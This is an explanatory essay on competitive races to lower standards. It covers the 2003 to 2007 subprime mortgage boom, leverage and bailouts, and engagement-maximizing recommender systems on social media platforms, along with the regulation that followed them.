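A lender that sold its loans earned a fee on each one and got its money back to lend again, so its profit depended mostly on how many loans it made and only slightly on how many borrowers repaid. Investors could usually make the lender buy back a loan that went bad within a few months, but they bore the loss on loans that went bad later.

The banks that bundled and held these loans increased their profits further with leverage, which means buying assets with borrowed money. A bank with 30-to-1 leverage has $30 of assets for every $1 of its own capital and owes the other $29. If its assets lose 3.3% of their value, it loses that $1 and is insolvent. The table assumes that assets earn 6% in a good year and borrowing costs 5%.

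| Assets per $1 of capital | Return on capital in a good year | Fall in asset values that wipes out the capital |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 15% | 10% |
| $20 | 25% | 5% |
| $30 | 35% | 3.3% |
| $40 | 45% | 2.5% |

As long as house prices rose, the bank with the most debt looked like the best-run one.

### The race from 2003 to 2007

Lenders made a little over $300 billion of subprime loans in 2003, about 8% of all new US mortgages. They made about $625 billion in 2005 and $600 billion in 2006, when subprime loans were 23.5% of the total.

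Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were the main enforcers of the old standards. Congress had created these two shareholder-owned companies to buy mortgages from lenders, and they only bought loans that met their rules. Once Wall Street banks would buy loans that broke those rules, lenders no longer needed Fannie and Freddie's approval. Fannie and Freddie's share of mortgages fell from 57% in 2003 to 42% in 2004 and 37% in 2006, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Inman's *Regulator eyes Fannie, Freddie's market share loss* (2006) reported that in 2005, private companies issued more mortgage securities than Fannie and Freddie for the first time, partly because borrowers wanted unconventional loans, such as those with no repayment of principal in the early years.

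Inside the lenders, staff who sold loans prevailed over staff who checked them. *All In*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report, describes New Century, once the second-largest subprime lender. The company's internal auditors rated the loan department "unsatisfactory" in seven of nine reviews. The head of the lending business cut the auditors' budget, complaining that they were trying to dictate business practices. New Century also dissolved a separate quality department that had found severe errors in its loans.

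Washington Mutual, one of the largest US savings banks, increased higher-risk loans from 19% of its lending in 2003 to 55% in 2006. Its regulator identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank between 2004 and 2008 but didn't force it to improve, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a US Senate report. The bank was profitable until 2006, so anyone comparing lenders by profit would have concluded that the deficiencies didn't matter.

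Leverage rose over the same years, though not at every bank. Slate's *Hock Around the Clock*, a review of the commission's findings, noted that by 2007 the five big investment banks had leverage ratios as high as 40 to 1 by one measure, and Citigroup had gone from 18 to 1 in 2000 to 32 to 1. Part of Citigroup's increase came at the end, when it had to take back assets it had kept off its books. JPMorgan Chase stayed between 20 and 22 to 1 throughout, and Wells Fargo was lower. Both survived, so a big bank evidently didn't have to match the highest leverage to stay in business.

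Citigroup's chief executive, Charles Prince, gave the best-known description of the race in July 2007, when he said that as long as the music was playing, "you've got to get up and dance". He was talking about loans for company takeovers, where standards had also slipped. He later told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that no single bank could credibly have withdrawn from that business, and that he had suggested regulators tighten the rules for everyone. Like similar statements from AI companies in 2026, his claim that no bank could credibly withdraw alone was convenient for him to believe but may have been true.

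### Fannie Mae's choice

Fannie Mae had to decide in 2005 whether to follow. In June, Thomas Lund, who ran its single-family mortgage business, gave colleagues a presentation with two options. The company could "stay the course", keeping its credit standards and losing more of the market, or "meet the market where the market is", accepting more risk. Lund recommended staying the course for the time being, testing whether the market had changed for good, and quietly building the ability to handle subprime loans in case it had.

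Levin (2010), a former Fannie Mae executive, told the commission that the company's first question was whether the changes were temporary or permanent. If they were temporary, the company could wait for its rivals to fail, but if they were permanent, it would lose customers every year it waited. The trade press thought at the time that private securities were probably there to stay.

Fannie's chief executive, Daniel Mudd, explained the decision to the commission's staff in 2010 (Morain, 2010, *Memorandum for the Record*). He recalled that Fannie's market share had dropped from the mid-50s to the mid-to-high 20s per cent, and agreed that this was a factor, though market share wasn't his main measure. He worried that a company nobody needed would eventually become unprofitable and fail at its public mission too. Customers, including Countrywide, the largest, were telling Fannie to buy a wider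 range of loans. The New York Times had reported a threat from Countrywide's chief executive. Mudd didn't remember a specific threat, but he said that customers with so many other buyers didn't need to make threats.

Mudd also saw Fannie as partly a business and partly a kind of regulator. These roles conflicted as soon as lenders could sell their loans to other buyers. A regulator that loses half its market because its rules are too strict can ask for more powers, but Fannie had shareholders. Mudd (2010) stressed its duty to them in his written testimony. He argued that Fannie had to deal with the market as it was.

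So the company bought more of the riskier loans, especially Alt-A loans, which often lacked full proof of income. Mudd said it charged higher fees for them and bought extra insurance. By 2007 the chief risk officer was complaining that Fannie planned to take more credit risk while cutting his budget by 16%.

Fannie loosened its standards less than its rivals did, and this limited the damage. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that, among borrowers with credit scores below 660, 6.2% of the mortgages that Fannie and Freddie had bought or guaranteed were seriously delinquent at the end of 2008, compared with 28.3% of those in private securities. But Fannie had very little capital for its size. At the end of 2007, Fannie and Freddie together had 75 times as many assets as capital, counting the loans they guaranteed. Alt-A loans were about a tenth of Fannie's mortgages but caused nearly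 half of its credit losses in 2008.

Fannie Mae also loosened its standards late. A lender that did so in 2003 had several years of rising house prices, which let borrowers in trouble sell or refinance. Borrowers who took out loans in 2006 and 2007 had almost no time to do either before prices stopped rising. Fannie therefore missed much of the profit from the good years and still took on many of the worst loans.

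### Did competition lower the standards?

The order of events suggests that competition pushed lenders to loosen standards, but house prices, interest rates and government policy were changing at the same time. Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven (2009), in *Credit Booms and Lending Standards*, tried to separate these effects using mortgage application records from across the US. They measured standards mainly by the share of applications that lenders rejected, adjusting for local differences such as income. Standards fell more where lending grew faster, and the entry of new lenders contributed to the decline. This held after they controlled for rising house prices and securitization. In an earlier version of the paper, they found that established lenders rejected fewer applicants after large new competitors arrived, which is closer to evidence that lenders copied their competitors.

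In their 2012 journal version, Dell'Ariccia and colleagues put more weight on borrowers' demand for credit. They found that where demand grew faster, lenders rejected a smaller share of applicants and paid less attention to the size of a loan relative to the applicant's income. The abstract no longer mentions new lenders. Both explanations could be right, since a boom in demand attracts competitors. But the change of emphasis is a reason to treat the effect of new lenders as plausible, not settled.

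Securitization is another possible cause. In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2009) tested this by comparing borrowers just above and just below a credit score of 620. Lenders use these scores to predict whether borrowers will repay, and by a rule of thumb, investors were much more willing to buy loans to people who scored at least 620. The two groups are almost equally risky, so they should default about equally often if lenders check them equally well. Among subprime loans with little documentation, the group just above 620 defaulted about 10% to 25% more often than the group just below. Keys and colleagues concluded that lenders had checked the higher-scoring group less carefully because they expected to sell the loans.

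Critics explained the same jump in defaults differently. The 620 cutoff came from Fannie and Freddie, which published research in the 1990s showing that about half of defaults involved borrowers with scores below 620, according to The New Republic's *Maybe Securitization Didn't Cause the Crisis*. Lenders may therefore have scrutinized applicants below 620 more closely, whether or not they meant to sell the loan. If so, borrowers just above the cutoff would default more often than those just below it, even when the lender kept the loan. The critics found similar jumps in parts of the market where loans above the cutoff were no easier to sell.

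In *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, Keys, Seru and Vig (2012) studied prime and subprime loans, including loans that banks had kept. They again found that securitization affected screening for subprime loans with little documentation, and that both the speed and the frequency of loan sales mattered. Lenders were less careful in screening on information that they didn't report to investors.

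The dispute is mainly about whether the jump at 620 can measure the effect of securitization. Even if the critics are right that it can't, securitization might still have made lenders careless both above and below 620. The later finding about unreported information fits the way proxies usually fail. Investors paid based on credit scores, so lenders delivered good enough scores and neglected what the scores missed, such as whether the borrower had a steady job.

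Simkovic (2013), in *Competition and Crisis in Mortgage Securitization*, blames competition more directly. When Fannie and Freddie were the main buyers, they monitored lenders and could refuse bad loans. As more buyers appeared and lenders merged into larger firms, lenders could sell to whichever buyer checked the loans least. Simkovic also describes two earlier American markets in mortgage-backed securities, in the late 1800s and the 1920s. Standards deteriorated in both, and private securitization largely disappeared for decades after each collapse. Failure did discipline these markets, but the effect seems to have lasted only while people remembered the collapses.

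Peter Wallison, a member of the commission, disagreed with this explanation. He argued in his *Dissenting Statement* (2011) that government housing policy caused the crisis, above all by requiring that a certain share of the loans Fannie and Freddie bought be to people with lower incomes. These goals probably had some effect. Mudd told the commission's staff that Fannie had at first expected some riskier products to help it meet the goals, but that some turned out to make them harder to meet. The timing counts against Wallison's argument, though, because Wall Street banks had no such goals and had already overtaken Fannie and Freddie when Fannie decided to follow them. Jaffee (2010) also found no evidence that the Community Reinvestment Act, a law that encourages banks to lend in poorer areas, had played a significant role.

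### Who lost and who had already been paid

By early 2011, about four million American families had lost their homes to foreclosure, and more than 26 million people were out of work, couldn't find full-time work or had stopped looking, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Households had lost nearly $11 trillion in wealth. Some of these people had taken out loans they couldn't afford, or lied to get them. Many others were hurt only because they worked for a company that lost its customers or owned a house near several empty ones.

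Careful lenders suffered as well. When banks with a lot of debt take losses, they may have to sell assets quickly, which lowers the value of the same assets at other banks. In GAO (2009), the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported that officials disagreed about how often this led to a downward spiral. If such spirals were common, the collapse reduced the profits of restrained firms as well as defectors, so it did less to make restraint look attractive.

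The top executives of Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns came out ahead even though both investment banks failed and the executives' remaining shares became nearly worthless. Defenders of Wall Street pay had used Dick Fuld, the head of Lehman, as proof that executives had every reason to be careful, because he supposedly lost $1 billion on shares he still held when the bank failed. But *The Wages of Failure* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann, 2010) found that the top five executives at Lehman and the top five at Bear Stearns had together received $491 million in cash bonuses and sold $1,966 million of shares from 2000 to 2008, in January 2009 dollars. *The Myth of Dick Fuld* (The Baseline Scenario, 2009) calculated that this was an average of $246 million each. The total was more than their shares had been worth at the start of 2000.

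Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2009), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, studied a larger group, the chief executives of almost 100 banks, and came to a different conclusion. These executives didn't sell shares ahead of the crisis, as they presumably would have if they had known a crash was coming. They lost more than $30 million each on average, though the median loss was closer to $5 million. Banks whose chief executives had more of their wealth tied to the share price did no better in the crisis, and there was some evidence that they did worse.

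The two findings are compatible. Fahlenbrach and Stulz show that bank chiefs mostly didn't foresee the crash. Bebchuk and colleagues show that executives at two of the worst banks could profit from years of risk-taking without foreseeing it, because they had already turned so much of their pay into cash. Bhagat and Bolton (2011) looked at 14 of the largest US financial companies and mostly agreed with Bebchuk and colleagues. They recommended requiring executives to keep their shares for at least two years after leaving.

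The leverage table shows how a bank's owner can end up better off even if the bank fails. Suppose two owners each put $1 into a bank and take out the profits every year. After four good years, the banks' assets fall by 3.3%.

| | 30-to-1 bank | 10-to-1 bank |
|---|---|---|
| Profits taken out over four years | $1.40 | $0.60 |
| Capital left after the fall | $0 | $0.67 |
| Total | $1.40 | $1.27 |

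The reckless owner ends up ahead, even though the bank has failed. If the assets fall by 5% instead, the careful owner's total drops to $1.10, while the reckless owner still has $1.40 and the bank's lenders lose the extra 50 cents. A worse crash therefore makes recklessness more attractive to the owner. This result depends on the good years lasting. If either crash had come after only two good years, the careful owner would have had more.

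### What became of the firms

The collapse didn't sort firms neatly by how careful they had been.

| Firm | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| New Century | Bankrupt in April 2007 |
| Bear Stearns | Sold to JPMorgan Chase in March 2008 with the central bank's help |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Under government control from September 2008 |
| Lehman Brothers | Bankrupt in September 2008 |
| Washington Mutual | Seized in September 2008 and sold to JPMorgan Chase |
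| Citigroup | Survived with $45 billion of government capital |
| Goldman Sachs | Took $10 billion from the government and repaid it in 2009 |

Goldman Sachs nearly doubled its leverage, from 17 to 1 in 2001 to 32 to 1 in 2007. But it began cutting its exposure to risky mortgages at the end of 2006 and later bet against them, which suggests that a defector with good information can benefit from the race and leave before it ends. Goldman also benefited when the government rescued the insurer AIG, which then paid Goldman nearly $13 billion it owed, so leaving early wasn't enough on its own.

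Fannie Mae briefly seemed to have benefited from being less reckless than its rivals. In early 2007, Lund told investors that the market now favoured Fannie because it had avoided subprime and other risky products, according to National Mortgage News' *Fannie Provides 10-K Target Dates*. (The SEC later sued Lund and Mudd, alleging that Fannie had understated how many such loans it had. Both settled without admitting wrongdoing.) Private buyers then pulled out, and by the end of 2007 Fannie and Freddie were buying about 75% of new mortgages. But house prices were falling, and the two companies had too little capital to survive. By the time the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission published its report in 2011, their rescue had cost taxpayers $151 billion, though they have since paid the government more in dividends than it put in.

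The clearest example of holding back is the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a government agency that insures mortgages. Its market share shrank rapidly during the boom because it effectively let Fannie, Freddie and private lenders take its business. Jaffee calls this "hard to fault in retrospect", though people questioned it at the time. The FHA insured only a few per cent of home-purchase loans in 2006 and more than a quarter in 2009. Restraint therefore helped it gain market share later, but many of the new loans went bad as house prices kept falling, and the agency needed $1.7 billion from the Treasury in 2013.

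The FHA could wait because it had no shareholders and couldn't go bankrupt. Its restraint was also partly involuntary, because the law limited the size of the loans it could insure. A private lender with the same standards would have needed enough savings, or patient enough investors, to survive about four years of losing customers.

JPMorgan Chase is a closer example of a private firm that gained from caution. It had made subprime loans too, but it entered the crisis strong enough to buy Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual cheaply. In 2013 it agreed to a $13 billion settlement over mortgage securities, many of which those two firms had sold before it bought them. JPMorgan's shareholders therefore bore some of the punishment for the defection of less careful rivals.

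### When everyone takes the same risk

A bank that fails alone can expect less help than one that fails along with all its competitors. Farhi and Tirole (2012) model this in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*. Moral hazard means taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss. It becomes collective when each bank's chance of a rescue depends on how many others have taken the same risk.

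The risk in their model is maturity mismatch, or borrowing short-term to buy assets that pay back over a long time. If lenders refuse to renew the loans, the bank runs out of cash. A government can help by lowering interest rates, but this helps all borrowers, including those who don't need it, and has other costs, so it is worth doing only when enough banks are in trouble.

Suppose a rescue costs the country $50 billion no matter how many banks need it, and each bank failure would do $10 billion of damage, so the government will step in only if more than five banks are failing. Each risky bank earns an extra $2 billion but has a 10% chance of losing $30 billion in a crash.

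| Number of risky banks | Is there a rescue? | Average gain from taking the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | No | $2 billion − $3 billion = −$1 billion |
| 6 or more | Yes | +$2 billion |

The prospect of a government rescue creates a tipping point here, not customers or competitors. The first bank to take the risk loses on average. If five banks have already taken it, the sixth gains, and its decision makes the risk profitable for the other five. The government would like to promise never to rescue any bank, but the banks know it will break that promise once enough of them are failing. They also have a reason to choose the same risks, so that they get into trouble together.

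Real rescues were less generous than this. Bear Stearns' shareholders got $10 a share, down from about $170 in January 2007, and Lehman's got nothing. But lenders to large banks have often done better. Both of the usual kinds of rescue protect at least some lenders without deposit insurance, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Governmental Rescues of “Too-Big-To-Fail” Financial Institutions* (2010), which traces major postwar American rescues back to 1974. A lender that expects this protection has little reason to charge a risky bank more. Cheap loans then help the bank take more risk, even if its own shareholders would lose everything in a crash.

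### How AI agents differ from mortgages

Mortgage lenders couldn't take back the loans they had made. When Fannie Mae realized in 2007 that prices were falling, it was still liable for the loans it had guaranteed in 2006. A firm that deploys a maximizing agent can change the agent's instructions in a minute. This should make a crash less likely to ruin the firm, but it also makes defecting safer, because a firm can copy a rival for two good years and stop at the first sign of trouble, much as Goldman did. The firm still can't undo what its agent has already done to other people, such as sending them spam or exposing their data.

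Bad loans also eventually hurt their owners in the financial system, who noticed when the payments stopped, so the race to loosen standards ended without any regulator stopping it. When breaking ranks harms third parties instead, no investor is left waiting for a payment, so it could go on much longer than the mortgage boom did.

A national fall in house prices hurt all the lenders at once. Separate shops don't share a risk like this unless their agents run on the same model. No government would rescue a vending machine business, but if hospitals and payment companies depended on the same faulty model, a government might feel it had to keep the model running and go easy on its developer. Deployers who expected this would have a reason to choose the most popular model, even if they thought a less common one was safer.

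## What happened when platforms raced to maximize engagement?

Platforms that maximized engagement (user activity such as watching, liking or commenting on posts and videos) grew enormously, and their rivals copied the methods that worked. Some tactics backfired, including showing too many ads and sending too many notifications, and companies cut back on those because it was more profitable in the long run. But no similar incentive made them stop competing for attention. Unlike the mortgage boom, this race hadn't ended in a collapse by December 2026.

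The maximizing agents in this case were recommenders, the AI systems that choose what each user sees next. They were among the first maximizing AI systems that companies deployed to billions of people. They can only pick and order posts, so they have much less freedom than an AI shopkeeper, but they usually keep maximizing viewing no matter how much people already watch.

### How a recommender works

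A recommender collects posts that a user might see, predicts how the user will react to each one, turns the predictions into a score and shows the highest-scoring posts first. It then uses the user's actual reactions to improve its predictions. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, describe the core of the score as a weighted sum:

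score = (w₁ × chance of a click) + (w₂ × chance of a like) + (w₃ × chance of a comment) + …

Engineers choose the weights and often add hundreds of other terms and adjustments, for instance to demote clickbait. When Facebook ranks notifications, it also predicts how likely the user is to turn them off, according to Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system*.

Companies improve these formulas by trial and error. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and some run more than 100,000. Companies will probably keep a change that brings more people back each day, so the testing pushes the whole system towards holding people's attention, even if nobody writes that down as the recommender's goal.

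The weak point is that people don't always want more of what they watch. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes the European Commission's complaint about users who repeatedly watch videos on weight loss or body image. TikTok's system counts this as interest and recommends more of the same.

### From clicks to watch time to short videos

Many early feeds showed posts in chronological order, so users reached the end once they had seen everything new. This limited how hard a platform could compete for attention, though it was more of a habit than a restraint norm, since nobody had promised to keep the order. Facebook dropped it early, and Instagram and Twitter followed in 2016.

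YouTube had ranked videos mainly by clicks, which rewarded misleading titles. In 2012 it began to give weight to how long people watched. Clicks fell at first, but more users came back in the long run, according to Cunningham and colleagues. YouTube then pursued this better proxy much harder, setting a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, about ten times the 2012 level. It reached the goal that October.

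Facebook changed its ranking formula in January 2018, after users began commenting and sharing less. It said it would favour "meaningful social interactions". Internal documents that came out in 2021 showed the weights: one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a plain reshare, and 30 for a substantial comment.

Suppose a user has a 20% chance of liking a friend's baby photo and a 1% chance of writing a long comment on it. For a political insult, the chances are 5% and 4%. If likes and comments counted equally, the photo would score 0.21 and rank above the insult, which would score 0.09. With Facebook's weights, the insult ranks higher, scoring 1.25 to the photo's 0.50.

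Political parties adapted quickly. In Poland, one party's social media team told Facebook that the change had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%. Polish voters got angrier politics whether or not they used Facebook, so some of the harm fell on people outside the platform.

Facebook's staff proposed fixes, but according to a 2020 memo, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg didn't want to apply one of them widely if it would materially reduce user interactions. Yet when the company cut the angry-face reaction's weight in its ranking formula to zero that September, users saw less misinformation and violence and were just as active as before. The weight had apparently done harm for about three years without making users more active.

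TikTok went further than either company. Its For You feed plays one video at a time, mostly from strangers, and learns from how long the user watches each one. This design weakened the network effects that had protected Facebook, because a newcomer could enjoy TikTok without friends there. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, also spent heavily on advertising it. By early 2023, people were spending 1.14 billion hours a day on TikTok, compared with 935 million on Instagram and 1.30 billion on Facebook, according to Yousef (2023) in *Social Media Scoop*.

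Facebook's first copy of TikTok, an app called Lasso, failed. Instagram launched its own short-video feature, Reels, in just over 50 countries in August 2020, and YouTube began testing Shorts the same year.

Investors punished Meta, the company that owns Facebook and Instagram, for falling behind. In February 2022, it reported the first ever fall in Facebook's daily users and said it was competing with TikTok for people's time. Its market value dropped by more than $230 billion in a day. (Apple's new privacy rules, which made Meta's ads less effective, were another reason for the fall.)

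Following TikTok was also expensive. Reels earned less from ads than the posts it displaced, and Meta continued with it despite estimating in October 2022 that this was costing more than $500 million a quarter. In 2023, Zuckerberg said people were spending 24% more time on Instagram since the launch of Reels, according to FOX 29's *People spent 24% more time on Instagram after launch of AI-powered Reels*. NDTV's *AI-Driven Algorithm Increases Screen Time Of Facebook, Instagram Users* reported that better recommendations had added another 6% to time spent on Instagram and 8% on Facebook by October 2024. These are the company's own figures, and other changes may explain part of the rise, but Meta's persistence suggests it believed them. By late 2025, Reels was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $50 billion a year.

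Users objected to the copying. In July 2022, after a campaign to "make Instagram Instagram again", Instagram temporarily cut back on recommended posts, which then made up a little over 15% of the feed. Less than two years later, recommended posts made up about half of what people saw on Instagram.

BeReal was one of the few rivals that held back from maximizing engagement. It asked users for one unedited photo a day and gave them little else to look at. It was hugely popular in 2022, then lost many of its users, and its owners sold it in 2024 for €500 million. Most new social apps fade, whether or not they maximize engagement, so BeReal's decline is only weak evidence that a platform had to maximize to survive.

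### When holding back earned more

Google had evidence by 2015 that showing people more ads could lose it money. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) examined "ads blindness", where users learn to ignore ads because earlier ones were bad.

A growing reluctance to click on ads is hard to measure because people who see more ads have more to click on, so they may click more even as their reluctance grows. Google therefore changed the ads for a fixed group of users for about three months, then showed that group and a comparison group identical ads. Any difference in how often the two groups clicked had to come from what the first group had learned.

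If a company shows 10% more ads and users gradually become 12% less likely to click on each one, total clicks rise by 10% at first but end up about 3% below where they started (1.10 × 0.88 = 0.97). A two-week test would probably miss the decline.

Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business. They worked on Google's search ads and had an interest in saying so, but a company is unlikely to halve its ads unless it expects to gain.

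Facebook saw a similar result when it sent some users only a few of the most relevant notifications. They used Facebook less at first, but by the end of the year-long test they were using it more than people who got the usual number, according to Meta's post quoted in *Analytics at Meta* (2023). Meta (2022) reported that Instagram later cut notifications substantially with no fall in engagement. Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) describes a further cut that raised the share of notifications people clicked on.

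Sigerson and colleagues collected more examples at a workshop with 26 experts, most of them from large platforms.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some penalties for low-quality posts, including clickbait | About 0.4% more posts viewed after a month | Less activity after two years |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | 0.5% less viewing after three weeks | More viewing after three months |
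| Facebook sent fewer notifications | Less time spent | More time spent after a year |
| Pinterest added alert badges | 7% more daily users | Still 2.5% more daily users |

The first three rows resemble the overoptimization measured in reward models. Pinterest's badges are the more typical case. The experts largely agreed that a change rarely hurts a platform in the long run if it helps in the short run. In 95% of 200 experiments at Netflix, two weeks of data would have led to the same decision as two months. Microsoft found no experiment in which a clear gain had turned into a clear loss, or the reverse.

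Short tests are worse at showing how large an effect will become. On social media, a change in ranking takes about a month to have half of its eventual effect on daily users. If the effect builds up smoothly, a two-week test picks up only about 30% of it.

Because these experiments compare two groups of users on the same platform, they also can't detect a loss of reputation that drives both groups away equally.

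Google and Facebook limited ads and notifications because they had found that doing so would increase revenue and use, which they were still trying to maximize. This kind of restraint protects users only from tactics that also cost the company money.

### Why the platforms didn't have to stop

A platform that gives up engagement ranking while its competitors keep it loses a lot of its users' time. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users had chronological feeds for three months during the 2020 US election. Average time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Twitter has kept some users on a chronological feed since 2016, and a 2022 study found that they saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

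Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion. A 10% to 20% drop in time spent would cost it $20 billion to $40 billion a year if revenue fell in proportion. Meta could make up some of this by showing more ads per minute, though Google's experience suggests this might not work for long. The estimate also assumes that rivals keep their ranked feeds. If all platforms switched to chronological feeds at once, each would probably lose less, because users would have fewer places to go.

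Chronological feeds aren't clearly better for society, either. Meta's ranking demotes unreliable sources as well as promoting engaging posts, so switching it off raised the share of untrustworthy content by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. But hateful and intolerant content fell by almost half, according to Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views*. Guess and colleagues found no significant change in political polarization or knowledge over the three-month experiment. A platform could keep demoting unreliable sources while giving less weight to engagement, but the experiment didn't test that.

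In early 2023, Smitha Milli and colleagues showed about 800 Twitter users posts from the engagement-ranked feed alongside the latest posts from accounts they followed, and asked the users directly what they wanted (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2025).

| Political posts | Ranked by engagement | Chronological |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed anger | 62% | 52% |
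| Attacked the other political side | 46% | 38% |

The political posts in Twitter's ranked feed made people feel worse about their opponents, and people wanted them slightly less than the political posts in the chronological feed. Overall, though, people slightly preferred the ranked feed's posts. Engagement was therefore a reasonable proxy for what users wanted in general, but a poor one for the political posts they wanted. Twitter had little commercial reason to fix this if people kept scrolling.

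People may also stay on a platform that they wish didn't exist. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, first released in 2023, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked more than 1,000 US college students to put a price on giving up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. These are the average answers from people who used the apps:

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Would want this much to quit alone | $59 | $47 |
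| Would pay this much for all participating students at their university to quit, themselves included | $28 | $10 |

A student who quits alone misses what everyone else is talking about, but would miss much less if all the others quit too. Students without accounts would have paid even more to get the others off the apps, $67 for TikTok and $39 for Instagram. Because these students don't use the apps, this is third-party harm in the strict sense.

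Students may be unusually sensitive to what their friends are doing, and their answers concern the apps as a whole, not how they rank posts. Still, the study helps explain why customers didn't punish the platforms. A company can't tell from its user count which people like its product and which feel trapped by it, and it can show ads to both.

### Growth through the backlash

Meta has faced more public anger than any other social media company. For each year, the table lists the main events, Meta's revenue, and the number of people who used at least one of its apps each day in December.

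| Year | Backlash | Daily users | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | July: US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announces a $5 billion penalty over privacy | 2.26 billion | $70.7 billion |
| 2021 | September and October: Frances Haugen's disclosures | 2.82 billion | $117.9 billion |
| 2022 | July: campaign against Instagram's copying of TikTok | 2.96 billion | $116.6 billion |
| 2024 | May: EU opens an investigation of Facebook and Instagram; November: Australia passes its under-16 law | 3.35 billion | $164.5 billion |
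| 2025 | December: Australia's law takes effect | 3.58 billion | $201.0 billion |
| 2026 | US jury verdicts; July: EU preliminary findings and Meta's appeal in Los Angeles; August: $18 billion settlement | Year not over | Year not over |

Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, had copied the internal documents that revealed the 2018 weights. She argued that the company knew a safer algorithm would make people spend less time on the site and click fewer ads. Zuckerberg replied that it was "deeply illogical" to think Facebook pushed angry content for profit, because advertisers don't want their ads next to it.

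Meta's revenue almost tripled between 2019 and 2025. Its only yearly fall, of about 1% in 2022, is better explained by Apple's privacy rules, a weak advertising market and competition from TikTok than by Haugen's disclosures the year before. Meta might have grown faster without the scandals. If so, the growth it lost was too small to give its rivals much reason to hold back.

The other platforms did well too. YouTube's advertising revenue rose from about $15 billion in 2019 to about $40 billion in 2025. ByteDance reportedly hoped for $186 billion in revenue in 2025, although much of its revenue comes from its Chinese apps (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

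### Has regulation changed what feeds maximize?

So far, regulation has mostly added costs and removed particular features. The FTC's 2019 order imposed new privacy controls on Facebook but did not change how it ranks content. The EU's first fine under its Digital Services Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading blue ticks and for failing to give access to data and advertising records.

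In 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman who said she became addicted to their platforms as a child. It awarded $6 million, citing designs that kept users hooked, according to NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026). The judge refused to overturn the verdict, Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reported, and both companies appealed in July. Meta argues that a teenager's mental health can't be blamed on a single app, and YouTube says it is a streaming service, not a social media site. In a separate case that year, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million over child safety.

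The $6 million Los Angeles verdict equals 16 minutes of Meta's revenue at its 2025 rate, and it matters mainly because thousands of similar claims were pending. The $18 billion settlement that Meta agreed to in August equals about 33 days of revenue.

Australia's law sets a minimum age for accounts and leaves the ranking of content unchanged for everyone else. Since December 10, 2025, the largest platforms have had to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts, or face fines of up to A$49.5 million. By mid-January, they had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. Meta complied but said it would be better for app stores to check ages. The law resembles the collective exit in Bursztyn and colleagues' experiment, because a 14-year-old who loses an account knows that most classmates should be losing theirs too.

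The EU's Digital Services Act is the most direct challenge to engagement ranking. Article 34 requires very large platforms to assess the risks created by their systems, including recommenders, and Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) describes how the Commission has used both articles against TikTok. The Commission reached similar findings on Meta in July.

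| Date in 2026 | Preliminary finding | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| February 6 | TikTok's design is addictive, including infinite scroll, autoplay and personalized recommendations | "Categorically false and entirely meritless" |
| July 10 | Facebook's and Instagram's designs are addictive in similar ways | Meta disagreed |
| July 24 | TikTok doesn't protect children's accounts from strangers | Promised to "engage constructively" |
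| November 6 | TikTok didn't properly assess or reduce the risk that its feed leads users into "rabbit holes" of harmful videos | "Fundamentally inaccurate" |

The last reply comes from Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). None of these findings is final. The Commission opened its investigation of TikTok in February 2024, so by November 2026 users had been watching the feed for almost three years while it was under investigation.

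A final decision could change how the feeds work. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA* that the Commission wants Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll, and could otherwise fine it up to $12 billion. Engagement ranking might be worth $20 billion to $40 billion a year to Meta worldwide. Europe provides a little under a quarter of Meta's revenue, so by the same rough estimate the ranking is worth $5 billion to $9 billion a year there. The maximum fine would cancel out between one and three years of those European gains, but less than one year of the worldwide gains. The act also allows daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, or about $10 billion a year for Meta, which would make defying an order unprofitable in Europe.

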